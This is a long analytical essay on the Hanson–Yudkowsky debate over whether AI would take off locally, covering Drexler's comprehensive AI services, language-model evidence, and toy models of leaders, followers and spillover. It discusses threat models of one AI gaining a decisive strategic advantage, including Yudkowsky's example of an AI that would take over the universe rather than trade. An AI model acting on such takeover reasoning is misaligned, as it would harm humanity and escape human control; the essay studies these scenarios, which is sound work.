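In "Wrapping Up", the 7 December post in which he quantified his doubts, Hanson described an AI industry with common standards, where developers share content. They improve their AIs mostly by gathering more and better content, and how fast they gather it depends mostly on how much they already have. Because the content is shared, this feedback speeds up all the developers together. The same feedback could help the largest firm get further ahead if each firm kept its own content, so Hanson's conclusion depends on the sharing as well as on the importance of content.

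Hanson then asked what it would take for architecture to give one project a decisive lead. He imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so gives the project just enough extra ability to find the next one. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Hanson thought this would be "nowhere near enough", and that a takeoff would need many more insights or much more powerful ones.

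Whether a factor of a million is enough depends on the project's starting share of the world's ability to innovate. A project that starts with a billionth would reach a thousandth. One that starts with a hundred-thousandth would end up with ten times as much as the rest of the world, if nothing leaked and the others made no progress. Hanson didn't give a starting share, so his arithmetic illustrates how large the task is but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

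Yudkowsky expected fewer insights, and at Jane Street he put the number at about ten, or perhaps just one or two important ones, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. If ten insights each doubled effectiveness, the total gain would be a factor of only 1,024, and each would have to quadruple effectiveness for the total to reach a million. But Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees implies that gains don't simply multiply along a single scale. If so, one insight could matter more than these factors suggest.

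Hanson's evidence was his own experience of AI research. He had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts", and too much effort put into designing systems that lacked content. He asked Yudkowsky what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful insights.

### From *The Age of Em* to AlphaGo Zero

Hanson restated his case in 2016 in *The Age of Em*, his book on brain emulations. The passage Muehlhauser quotes from it gives fifteen arguments against a local takeoff. Several extend what Hanson had said in 2008. In sixty years of AI research, he wrote, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to how well systems worked, new proposals were increasingly rare, and progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. Others are about economics, such as the argument that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser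 admired the density of the passage but agreed with a reader who checked some of the cited works and found they gave weaker support than Hanson's wording implied.

The next year, Yudkowsky saw a case that he thought favoured him. AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It surpassed the best humans after three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that this was a victory for architecture. The program discarded the Go tactics that people had worked out over centuries and played better than the earlier versions that had used them. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two.

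He also took Hanson's view to imply that no single laboratory should get far ahead, because making an AI good at anything requires parts that many companies supply. AlphaGo Zero needed few such parts. He wrote that if others couldn't build it, this was because Google had special chips that weren't generally available, or because DeepMind had unusual expertise in using existing ideas, or both.

That explanation also partly supports Hanson. The existing ideas included a type of neural network called a ResNet, so DeepMind was building on methods that were already available. It may have kept to itself the skill needed to make them work. Such skill consists largely of small practical details, and it was Hanson who had stressed their importance.

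Hanson replied that he had always expected some simple, general tools to be powerful. Computers already sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people do, using simple methods that work in many fields. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool. In his experience, though, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and in those combinations the details matter more than the architecture. He thought the best evidence would come from systems with a broad range of abilities, and that little could be learned about them from a program that plays one game. He conceded that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

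Both men accepted that Go is a special case. Its rules are known exactly, so a program can generate endless practice games without outside data. Yudkowsky also said that AlphaGo Zero was plainly not a general AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, did need human data to get started.

### What language models support

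Large language models, which learn to predict text, provide the broader kind of evidence that Hanson asked for. This evidence supports parts of each man's case.

Hanson's forecast that designs would converge has held up well. Most language models use one basic neural network design, the transformer, and programs that handle images or speech often use it too. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* therefore sides with him on whether improvements would spread, since a better transformer would help in all these fields. It also sides with him on whether systems could exchange learned content, but several readers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that two language models can learn from each other's outputs but can hardly exchange learned content in its internal form. Another thought that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which is what Yudkowsky would have predicted. A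 common design makes methods easier to share, but, as Yudkowsky had argued with his example of two copies of one program, it need not make learned content portable.

Hanson's emphasis in 2008 on inheriting a large body of human content also looks good. Developers train language models on a substantial part of everything people have written, and they put a lot of work into choosing the mixture. According to the same retrospective, the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists 18 authors for data, more than for architecture. Training by trial and error, which AlphaGo Zero relied on, needs less of this inheritance, so the evidence for Hanson weakens as developers depend more on such training.

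Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how AI systems would acquire inherited knowledge. A language model's knowledge comes from a general learning method that forms its own internal concepts from text, not from statements written out by people, as in Cyc. The learning usually starts again for the next large model, which resembles the relearning from standard data that he described in 2008. The text is raw data for the model, but producing it took a great deal of human thought, so the success of language models doesn't show that unprocessed observations and a good architecture would be enough.

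Human language also serves as a common format, like the one in the adapter example. A model that can read and write English doesn't need a separate translator for every other model that can. Nobody designed English for this, and much of what a model has learned may be hard to put into words, but English has saved developers from having to agree on a new standard first.

Yudkowsky claims that language models support his side more strongly than this. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, he said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued for in the debate. He also said that Hanson had expected AIs to need separate training in many specific fields. The retrospective found no clear prediction of this kind in the debate, although Yudkowsky did say that an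 AI with human-like skill in one difficult field would be able to learn many others. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a similar case in a comment on Yudkowsky's article. He wrote that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a very simple, "off-the-shelf" transformer and a great deal of computing power, and beat many specialised programs. This is evidence that one architecture can do a lot. But rivals can also use an off-the-shelf architecture, so it can't by itself explain why one project would get far ahead.

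The evidence on computing power favours Hanson more clearly. After the Jane Street debate, he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. The retrospective finds support for this from 2012 onward. That year, AlexNet, an image-recognition program, used graphics chips to run a much larger neural network than before. Yudkowsky told Ngo that recent results had come from huge amounts of computing, but he attributed this to the limitations of researchers, who had not found better algorithms. If he is right, an AI that was better at research might still find better ones, and past dependence on hardware would be a poor guide to what it could do.

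The evidence on the number of insights is harder to judge. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred little things, which sounds like Hanson's view of progress. But small improvements don't necessarily spread faster than big ones. A rival can learn a single big idea from a paper or a conversation, while a hundred tricks may stay in the heads and code of their developers. Hanson's group outgrows the loner only if its members share their improvements, and a firm with many small ones may prefer to keep them to itself.

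Hanson has kept to his main conclusion. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson puts the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world at less than 1%. In that interview, Hanson compared AIs to firms, which are already far more capable than any single person and can improve themselves, yet don't take over the world. Code improves warehouses, people improve code, and investors put their money wherever improvement is cheapest, so no part of the economy stays far ahead of the rest for long. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he still expects that the world economy may one day double every few months.

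Hanson's stated reasons now rely less on standards than in 2008. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he describes three kinds of advance as rare: very large single steps, techniques that improve many abilities at once, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for a long time. A local takeoff would need all three together. Only the last concerns sharing, and a project could keep such a secret even if its AI had the same design as everyone else's.

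## Whether general ability can be assembled from specialised parts

To trade abilities, AIs need a common format, and their abilities must also come in pieces that still work inside another system. The first requirement is a matter of standards and the second is a matter of modularity, and a technology can meet either without the other. A camera with a detachable lens is modular, but if the maker uses a proprietary mount, the lens won't fit other makers' cameras. Two novelists who use the same word processor share a standard and can easily exchange chapters, but a chapter from one novel is useless in the other because their novels aren't modular.

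Camera makers could agree on a mount, or somebody could sell a converter, but no shared file format would let novelists improve their books by swapping parts. If general intelligence is more like a novel than a camera, an AI project could keep most of its gains to itself even with excellent standards.

### An economy that makes only toasters

Yudkowsky ruled out a collective takeoff by narrow AIs partly because of the difficulty of trade and partly because he thought human-like skill in even one field needs a whole mind behind it. He described the brain as an "economy of mind", in which specialised parts pass information to one another as if along production lines, and any single human ability is a final product. He compared an AI with human-like skill in only one field to a global economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A world that can make toasters already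 has steelworks and wire factories, so it could make dishwashers too.

He made an exception for programs such as Deep Blue, which beat people at chess in an inhuman, specialised way. The jobs he had in mind draw on many fields at once, need long-range plans in the real world, or call for new hypotheses. He didn't think an AI could replace a person in one such job, biology research for example, unless it could also learn many others. He therefore predicted that we won't see a population of AIs that each have human-level common sense in only one field but can together do everything a person can.

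The exception makes the prediction hard to test, because whenever a narrow program outperforms people, Yudkowsky's defenders can say that it did so in the way Deep Blue did. The prediction would clearly fail only if an AI could respond sensibly to situations its makers never foresaw, throughout one difficult field, and still couldn't learn another field.

The comparison also leaves out trade between specialists. The global economy can't make only toasters, because it has nobody to buy steel from, but a single firm can, because it buys its steel, wire and electricity from others. A narrow AI biologist might likewise buy its long-range planning from another AI. To rule this out, Yudkowsky needs either his separate claim that AIs of different designs can hardly trade, or a further claim that the parts of a mind must work together too closely for any market to connect them. If AIs had good standards,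 only the second claim could still hold.

### Services that develop services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes in detail a future much like the one Yudkowsky had ruled out. Drexler calls his model comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or recognising a face, and the client may be a person or another program. Complex services use narrower ones. In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, because the collection can develop new ones.

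Suppose a client wants software that finds cracks in bridges from drone photographs, and no existing service does this. One service discusses the request with the client and writes a specification. Others propose designs, build them, test them and look for faults. Once the software is in use, another service monitors it and arranges upgrades. The collection of services can now inspect bridges, although none of the services that built the new software has changed itself, and the new software cannot develop software.

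Drexler thinks people expect AIs to improve themselves because they model AIs on living things. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, but AI developers can separate learning from acting. For example, a company can collect data from all its self-driving cars, train a better driving program centrally, test it and send it to every car. If AI services take over more and more of AI research, they will also improve the tools that research depends on, and progress could become very fast. Drexler accepts that this could amount to an intelligence explosion, but he expects the improvement to be spread across many systems instead of happening inside one.

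Drexler gives two reasons to expect specialisation. One is that many bodies of knowledge have little to do with one another. A system can learn organic chemistry without learning customer relations, so developers can train for both in parallel. The other is that the daily work in such fields rarely overlaps, so combining it would bring little benefit. Even when a task needs wide knowledge, he argues, the system can have a narrow job. A translation system would benefit from knowing psychology, history and engineering, but developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency will get a system that spends all its computation on translating.

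Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. He claimed that a system with that much knowledge could learn other jobs, and a translator that understands engineering might need little extra training to do some of them. The two men disagree more about whether anyone would want to keep a capable system in one job than about how much knowledge it needs.

Drexler's model leaves open who owns the services. He titled one section of the report "R&D automation is compatible with both strong and weak centralization". In his example of the cars, the company with the most cars on the road has an advantage because it collects the most experience. If one company owned the bridge inspector, the translator and all the services that develop services, there would be no single self-improving AI, but the company could still outgrow the rest of the world. So even if Drexler is right that ability divides into parts,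 the parts may not be for sale.

### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovations

Hanson responded to the report with a blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). Something is lumpy if most of it comes in a few large pieces. Hanson had argued against a local takeoff on the grounds that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that most progress comes from many small advances. He pointed out that Drexler made a similar argument about tasks. Tasks are lumpy if having one system do a wide range of them is much more efficient than splitting them up.

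An industry can have lumpy products or tasks without lumpy innovation. An airliner is a very lumpy product, since half of one can't fly, but manufacturers improve it through thousands of small changes and their rivals keep up. The lumpiness of innovation matters more directly for locality. In an earlier post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), Hanson wrote that a team that finds one big lump might jump well ahead of the others. The lumpiness of tasks affects how much such a team gains, because if one system does every job, the team that leads in building it leads in all those jobs.

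Hanson compared AI services to firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry, and these monopolists to merge into a few giants that would run everything. Most scholars today, he wrote, don't think that unregulated firms would grow so large. Economists find that a firm tends to do better making something itself, rather than buying it, if it has to coordinate the work tightly with its central decisions or if it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought that people who expected one huge, unstructured AI were repeating an old mistake about firms, as well as a beginner's mistake about software.

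The theory he cites doesn't settle the matter, however, because Yudkowsky's picture of the brain meets both of the theory's conditions for making a part instead of buying it. A mind should make both planning and language itself if the two have to adjust to each other many times a second. It also can't contract for planning if nobody can specify what planning has to deliver to language. The comparison with firms is useful mainly for identifying these as the facts to look for.

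### Evidence that would change Hanson's mind

In 2018, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending", and Hanson wrote a post that year partly in answer. He considered one unusually large advance, such as AlphaGo Zero, weak evidence, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence of how large earthquakes usually are. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed looking at citations. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, most fields show nearly the same distribution, with a few papers far above the rest. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its top papers should stand out even more.

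Hanson later acknowledged that citations might reflect only how an advance ranks within its field. Every field would then show the same distribution of citations, however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that patent data might be more relevant.

He described a more direct test in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, vary the effort they put into filling in each one, and measure how much each factor matters. An architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but makes little difference to a takeoff, while one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead. Hanson said he would also be influenced by evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates.

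A reader of the 2018 post raised a difficulty that none of these tests deals with well. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and although none added to its yield alone, together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. An AI might similarly need a hundred small advances before it could do research. Its abilities would then jump even though no single innovation was large, and citation counts would not show this. But such a jump puts one team far ahead only if that team gets the last advance well before its rivals, who may be close behind if they already have the other ninety-nine.

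### Why the critics expected larger systems

Critics of Drexler's report mostly argued that tasks are harder to divide into separate parts than he thought. Richard Ngo, who had discussed the ideas with Drexler over several months, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified AI.

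Ngo gave the example of writing his own essay. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's views in mind and revise it as he wrote, drawing on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also noted that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need those faculties, it would probably be cheaper to build them once, in a single system.

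He didn't deny that an advanced AI might have modules, but he doubted that modules with roles chosen by people, or even understood by them, could compete with whatever structure emerges from training. If modules without such roles counted as services, he wrote, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service. Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, pointed out that in image recognition and language, systems that learned a whole task from start to finish had beaten systems that engineers had divided into stages. Shah expected Drexler's services to come first and a single AI to outperform them at most tasks later. Peter McCluskey, another critic Hanson quotes, was mildly persuaded by Drexler but thought that modularity matters less in machine learning than in ordinary software.

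Hanson answered that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of structure, and that broader ones will need much more. That may be true, but structure that only the system can use doesn't help a buyer. A market needs parts whose function an outsider can describe and test. If training produces the most effective division of labour but people can't tell what each part does, the most effective parts will be the hardest to sell.

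Ngo conceded that narrow services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single AI could do nearly all of them. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding law as they do. A market of narrow AIs could then transform the economy even if Yudkowsky was right that human-like understanding needs a whole mind.

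### The cost of a general model

Drexler published just before general language models became prominent. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from more than four years later, argues that he left out foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The essay illustrates the difference with invented costs. If automating each task from scratch cost $1 trillion, companies would start with the most profitable tasks and work slowly through the rest. If instead a general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation cost $1 billion, the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks would cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. Automation would then arrive all at once, which the essay calls the opposite of what Hanson predicted.

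This is a lump in spending and in the range of tasks a system can do, but not necessarily in innovation, because the general model may combine thousands of small improvements and several companies may each build such a model. The essay says the suddenness is debatable, since each GPT model was more general than the one before.

The essay's point about competition bears more directly on whether a takeoff would be local. Leading models cost so much to train that only a few firms can supply them, and the essay predicts that a firm whose models use a hundredth of the leader's training compute would have almost no customers. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, also notes that Drexler says little about the trend towards models that only a few players can afford. The essay still predicts specialised AIs, mainly because they cost less to run. A translator can be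 much smaller than a model that does the work of a chief executive. But most of these specialised AIs would be modified versions of a few general models, so their makers would depend on the firms that supply those models.

### Which parts a buyer can get

Four common arrangements show how far today's AI divides into parts, and whether anybody can buy them separately.

A general model uses one network to translate, write code and summarise contracts. Engineers can't cut out its skill with contracts and fit it into a model of another design, so nobody sells that skill as a component. A customer can pay to use the whole model or, if the developer releases it, obtain a copy.

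Fine-tuning means continuing a general model's training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions. It costs far less than the original training. Customers can buy the resulting specialist as a complete model, and in some cases the extra training is stored in a small file of adjustments that can be distributed separately. But the file works only with the model its makers started from. Firms can therefore trade improvements between systems built on the same general model, which resembles the exception Yudkowsky allowed for AIs that share a family of code.

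A mixture-of-experts model is built from many small specialised networks, called experts, and a component that sends each fragment of text to a few of them. Drexler cites a 2017 translation system by Shazeer and colleagues, in which thousands of experts began with the same structure and specialised during training. He took this as a sign that division of labour is useful even within a task that looks indivisible. But the experts specialise in odd features of grammar and meaning rather than in jobs a customer would recognise, and they learn alongside the component that assigns their work. An expert moved to another model would receive inputs it couldn't use. Engineers can sometimes merge networks that share an ancestor, but there is no general market in experts. These models therefore support Drexler's view that specialisation is useful, but also Yudkowsky's view that AI systems would find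 it difficult to trade parts.

Agents that call outside tools come closest to Drexler's services. Given a request, a general model decides whether it needs a web search, a calculation or an answer from another model, then sends a query and reads the result. Customers can buy nearly all these tools separately and replace one with another, because the model calls them through common protocols. Systems of any design can trade finished answers in this way.

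So far, developers have mostly used a general model to coordinate the tools, which fits an argument in Ngo's essay. He expected that combining many services to do unfamiliar work would itself require a broad understanding of the world. He guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of narrower services too, in which case the disagreement is about whether such a coordinator could compete with a general one.

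### General models against specialists

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, allows an unusually close comparison between specialised and general systems. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, was given the problems in English and solved five of the six within the contest's limit of four and a half hours.

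The problems were different, and Gemini came after another year of progress. Google DeepMind had also given this general model extra training in mathematical reasoning and access to a collection of worked solutions. Even so, the result goes against the idea that the best performer in a demanding field will be a system built only for that field. Specialised tools can still be useful, since a general model can use the same separate program that checked every step of AlphaProof's proofs.

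In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent restatement of his views, Drexler argues that events have supported them. He writes that systems with several components have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. He describes diverse models, copied across many machines, filling thousands of distinct roles. This is a fair description of how companies use AI, and it counts against the expectation that one continuous mind would do all the work. But the number of roles is weak evidence of the number of suppliers. If one copy of a model proposes a plan, another criticises it and a third carries it out, the work is divided three ways but all the ability comes from one developer.

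Yudkowsky's prediction has matched the internal structure of these systems better than Drexler's 2019 picture has, since the AIs that do the widest range of demanding work are general ones. Drexler was more accurate about how people use them.

### A general core with traded accessories

AI companies therefore train a core as a whole and can buy accessories for it. A hypothetical example illustrates how this affects a lead. Two companies start level, then one improves its core by 5% a month and the other by 3%. Both buy the same accessories, which improve by 4% a month.

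How far ahead the leader gets depends on how the core and the accessories work together. Suppose a better core makes proportionally better use of every accessory, so that a company's overall ability is its core multiplied by its accessories. After two years, the leader is about 59% ahead. Improvement in the accessories doesn't change this lead, because it multiplies both companies' ability by the same factor. Suppose instead that accessories can do work the core would otherwise have to do, so that overall ability is the sum of the two. If the core and the accessories contribute equally at the start, the leader is only about 26% ahead after two years.

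Trade in accessories thus holds back a leader to the extent that accessories can replace the core. A proof checker or a database of chemical reactions may let a weaker model do work that once needed a stronger one. A tool that only a very capable model can use well adds to the leader's advantage, since the leader gains most from it. Shared standards make both kinds of tool easier to buy, so they don't always favour the laggards.

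Improvements to the core spread less easily, only partly because of incompatible formats. The core can't be split into components that a rival could buy, and its owner may prefer to sell the model's answers rather than the model itself. A company could therefore pull ahead even if every tool worked with every model, but it would have to improve its core faster than the other companies that can afford to build one.

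## Whether a local takeoff needs barriers to sharing

Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky expected an AI to take off locally because of standards barriers, and he had some grounds for saying so. In the post Hanson was answering, Yudkowsky called the difficulty of connecting different AIs "the next step toward understanding why" a single system would probably take off. But Yudkowsky also called it "a force for localization", and he had other such forces in mind.

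### One force among several

Yudkowsky gave the other reasons in a comment on a 27 November post about nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), where he previewed how AI would differ (Hanson and Yudkowsky). He expected faster feedback in AI, because an AI that improves AI design can use the better design in its next round of work. He thought existing computers could do far more than anyone knew how to make them do, so a better program might not have to wait for better chips. He also expected bigger gaps between projects, because insights would matter more. He listed barriers to trade between AIs after these reasons.

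Even if every AI had the same design, so that any of them could use any other's improvements, one project could still find an important insight first, apply it at once on computers it already owned, and use the improved AI to look for the next one. Its rivals would benefit only if they learned the insight, and the project might keep it secret or be far ahead before it leaked.

Hanson's other summaries of the case don't mention standards. On 30 November he wrote that the speed was the hardest part to believe, because the timescale was "so much shorter than team lead times and reaction times". On 10 December, after the exchange about standards, he again objected mainly to the growth, which he put at more than twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected bringing an AI to a critical point to take some years. He expected the AI to improve by two to six orders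 of magnitude between that point and having nanotechnology, and by more afterwards.

Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives better support to Hanson's reading. In it he asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the others, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not enter the chimpanzee gene pool. So Yudkowsky did think that a leader can pull far ahead only if its improvements fail to spread, at least for a time. But incompatible design is only one possible reason they might not spread.

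Hanson later stated the condition more broadly. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his 2023 view that the leading venture must "prevent other ventures from using its key innovation during this explosive period". Speed alone could achieve this if the explosive period ended before rivals could copy the innovation.

The essay answers Hanson by arguing that a superintelligent AI could create its own economy from scratch. A commenter objected that an AI has such powers only after it has pulled ahead of all the others, so they can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. They also can't explain how it kept rivals out during that period.

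### Three technology landscapes

Yudkowsky described how sharing might fail to prevent a winner in a comment under "Total Tech Wars", Hanson's post of 29 November. He distinguished three kinds of "tech landscape":

1. In a smooth landscape, nobody takes everything, even if the competitors share nothing.
2. In a steep landscape, the outcome depends on sharing. If the competitors keep their technology to themselves, one of them pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates the rest. If they share, the leader controls only a small part of the total progress and cannot.
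3. In a landscape with cliffs, or one where progress is naturally hard to share, somebody can win despite efforts to share. The competitors may trade everything they know until one of them makes a further discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world. Or one may withdraw from the agreement, keep watching what the others publish, and win with its private advantages.

He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the steep landscape and AI in the one with cliffs. A standards barrier can put a technology in the last category, but a cliff is enough by itself.

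A project that leaves a sharing agreement needs some other advantage to pull far ahead, such as growth that speeds up as the project improves or a discovery worth more than all the shared ones. In the earlier example of ten firms, the one that used everyone's discoveries and hid its own never got more than 12.5% ahead.

Hanson's post had warned that such races can be self-fulfilling. Suppose two countries would both share their research if each trusted the other to do so. If each comes to believe that the other wants total victory, both will hoard their research, and one of them may then win everything, as they feared. Hanson wrote that people can see any technology as winner-take-all merely because they expect others to see it that way. Yudkowsky would need an argument that didn't rely on this effect to show that AI was more winner-take-all than everything humans had built before.

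Yudkowsky agreed that expectations could decide the outcome in a steep landscape, but denied that they would in other landscapes. He also thought some competitors would choose to win no matter how peaceful the general mood was. In his example, an AI that valued sharing and trading technology at 10 units and taking over the universe at 1,000 would take over if it had a decisive advantage and cared about nothing else. Hanson accepted that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight instead of trading, but said he was still waiting for the argument that one AI would get such an advantage.

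Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed cliffs at length. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly worse one that has already transformed the world. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with nineteen of the twenty critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's intelligence. He said the first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but it was not almost as useful. Chimpanzees, he added, have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment.

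If Yudkowsky is right about AI, ten projects could share nineteen insights, and the one that found the twentieth would still leap ahead. As in the earlier comparison with the nuclear bomb, its lead would last only until the others got that insight too. Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, while developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it didn't explain how effort turns into ability in either case.

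### A leader and a follower

A toy model, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky used, can separate the effect of sharing from the effect of how growth works. Let *A*₁ be the leader's ability and *A*₂ the follower's. Each grows at a rate *r* times its own level, and the follower also gains from spillover, in proportion to how far behind it is:

d*A*₁/d*t* = *rA*₁

d*A*₂/d*t* = *rA*₂ + *s*(*A*₁ − *A*₂)

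If *s* is zero, the barrier blocks all sharing, yet the ratio of their abilities stays constant, as in the earlier example of two projects that exchange nothing. A barrier alone is therefore not enough to produce a local takeoff.

Any spillover shrinks the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's. If the leader starts out twice as able and the follower closes 10% of the gap each month, the leader is only about 18% ahead after a year. Hanson had this kind of world in mind, where even imperfect sharing keeps competitors close in ability.

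The result changes if growth feeds on itself more strongly. Let each project grow at *c* times the square of its level, so that doubling its ability quadruples the speed at which it improves:

d*A*₁/d*t* = *cA*₁²

d*A*₂/d*t* = *cA*₂² + *s*(*A*₁ − *A*₂)

The ratio now widens whenever *cA*₂ is greater than *s*, which means that the follower's own proportional growth rate exceeds the rate at which it closes the gap by copying. This condition depends on the follower's level, but the leader is more able and so grows even faster.

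The table shows the levels at time 0.9 if *c* is 1, the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower starts at 1.

| Spillover *s* | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 17 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 110 | 47 | 2.3 |

With *s* at 2, the leader's advantage at first falls from 10% to about 7%. Once the follower's level passes 2, it grows again, although the follower is still learning from the leader. So a project can pull ahead without a complete barrier, provided that growth accelerates in this way. Spillover still cuts the final ratio from 11 to 2.3.

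In the model, *s* stays constant while both projects improve. That may be wrong, because a project that is better at research should also be better at understanding its rivals' papers and products. If spillover grows with the follower's ability, so that *s* equals *kA*₂, the ratio widens only if *c* is greater than *k*. In other words, AIs' ability to invent must improve faster than their ability to copy. Yudkowsky's claims about incompatible designs matter more in this version, because they are reasons to expect *k* to be small.

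No project could have a lead if every improvement instantly reached every other project in usable form. A local takeoff therefore needs some obstacle to sharing, but that obstacle could be secrecy or delay instead of a difference in design.

It is disputed whether growth would resemble the squared version. Hanson thought it was easy to pick two things that speed each other up, ignore diminishing returns, and derive growth that accelerates to infinity. The squared model has this flaw, since the leader's ability becomes infinite shortly after time 0.9. Hanson said many such loops usually add up to steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

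*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (Millidge, 2025) gives a related reason to expect many competing AIs. Millidge thinks runaway self-improvement needs returns to intelligence that at least keep pace with it, but that most real-world returns diminish.

In Yudkowsky's own growth model, researchers run on the computers they are improving. Computing power that grew exponentially with human researchers would then grow faster than exponentially, as long as improvements remained available. But he applied this model to a whole civilisation, so by itself it implies a fast takeoff, and something else has to make the takeoff local.

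The leader-and-follower model also leaves out computing power, money and governments, treats ability as a single number, and assumes the leader learns nothing from the follower. It has no rivals who try to hold the leader back. Millidge points out that when one species does very well, others face pressure to evolve ways to counter it, which reduces its advantage. AI projects might similarly specialise against whichever project was ahead, without learning any of its secrets.

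### Copying that arrives late

Perfect copying can also leave a large gap if it is slow. Suppose a follower reproduces everything the leader does, but always four months later. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as able as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is sixteen times as able. These gaps can exist even when the two designs are fully compatible.

In his post of 27 November, Yudkowsky imagined an extreme case of this, in which several countries race to produce brain emulations while sharing some of their results. If emulations think ten thousand times as fast as people, a lead of fifty minutes gives the leading country's emulations about a year of extra research, and a lead of one day gives them about 27 years. He accepted that the danger largely disappears if emulations arrive while computers are still slow. At a hundredth of human speed, a day's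 lead gives them less than fifteen minutes of extra thought.

However, the delay may not stay at four months. Today, copying a rival's method involves people who read papers, change jobs and run experiments. If AIs take over that work, copying should get faster too. If the delay falls to one month when ability doubles every month, the leader will still be only twice as able as the follower. Acceleration increases the gap only if copying speeds up less than invention does.

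A leader would also have to worry about partners who only pretend to share. Yudkowsky observed that a country could publish its methods for running emulations, but would have to trust that none of its partners was "holding back a trick" that made their emulations ten times faster. An agreement can survive some cheating when progress is slow, because there is time to discover it. But if a trick produces years' worth of research overnight, even a partner who wants to share has a reason to keep it secret.

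### How large a lead would have to be

A project sixteen times as able as its nearest rival does not necessarily have a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He thought a takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would probably give one project such a lead, because the first project would finish before a second had begun. In a slower takeoff, several projects might be under way at once.

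Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the second half of this in a 2019 post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". He argued that if AI makes technology advance much faster than it did during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of a year or so might be worth as much as a lead of decades was then. This applies the fixed-delay argument to a takeoff that lasts years. In a later review of the post, he wrote that one of its key arguments was flawed and offered an improved version.

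The number of rivals matters as well as the size of the lead. Millidge distinguishes between being more powerful than any one rival and being more powerful than all of them combined. Suppose a leader faces ten equal rivals who are four months behind and combine against it, and that their abilities simply add up. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as able as each rival and has a sixth of the total, so together they can stop it. If ability doubles every month, the leader is sixteen times as able as each rival and has about 62% of the total, so they can't.

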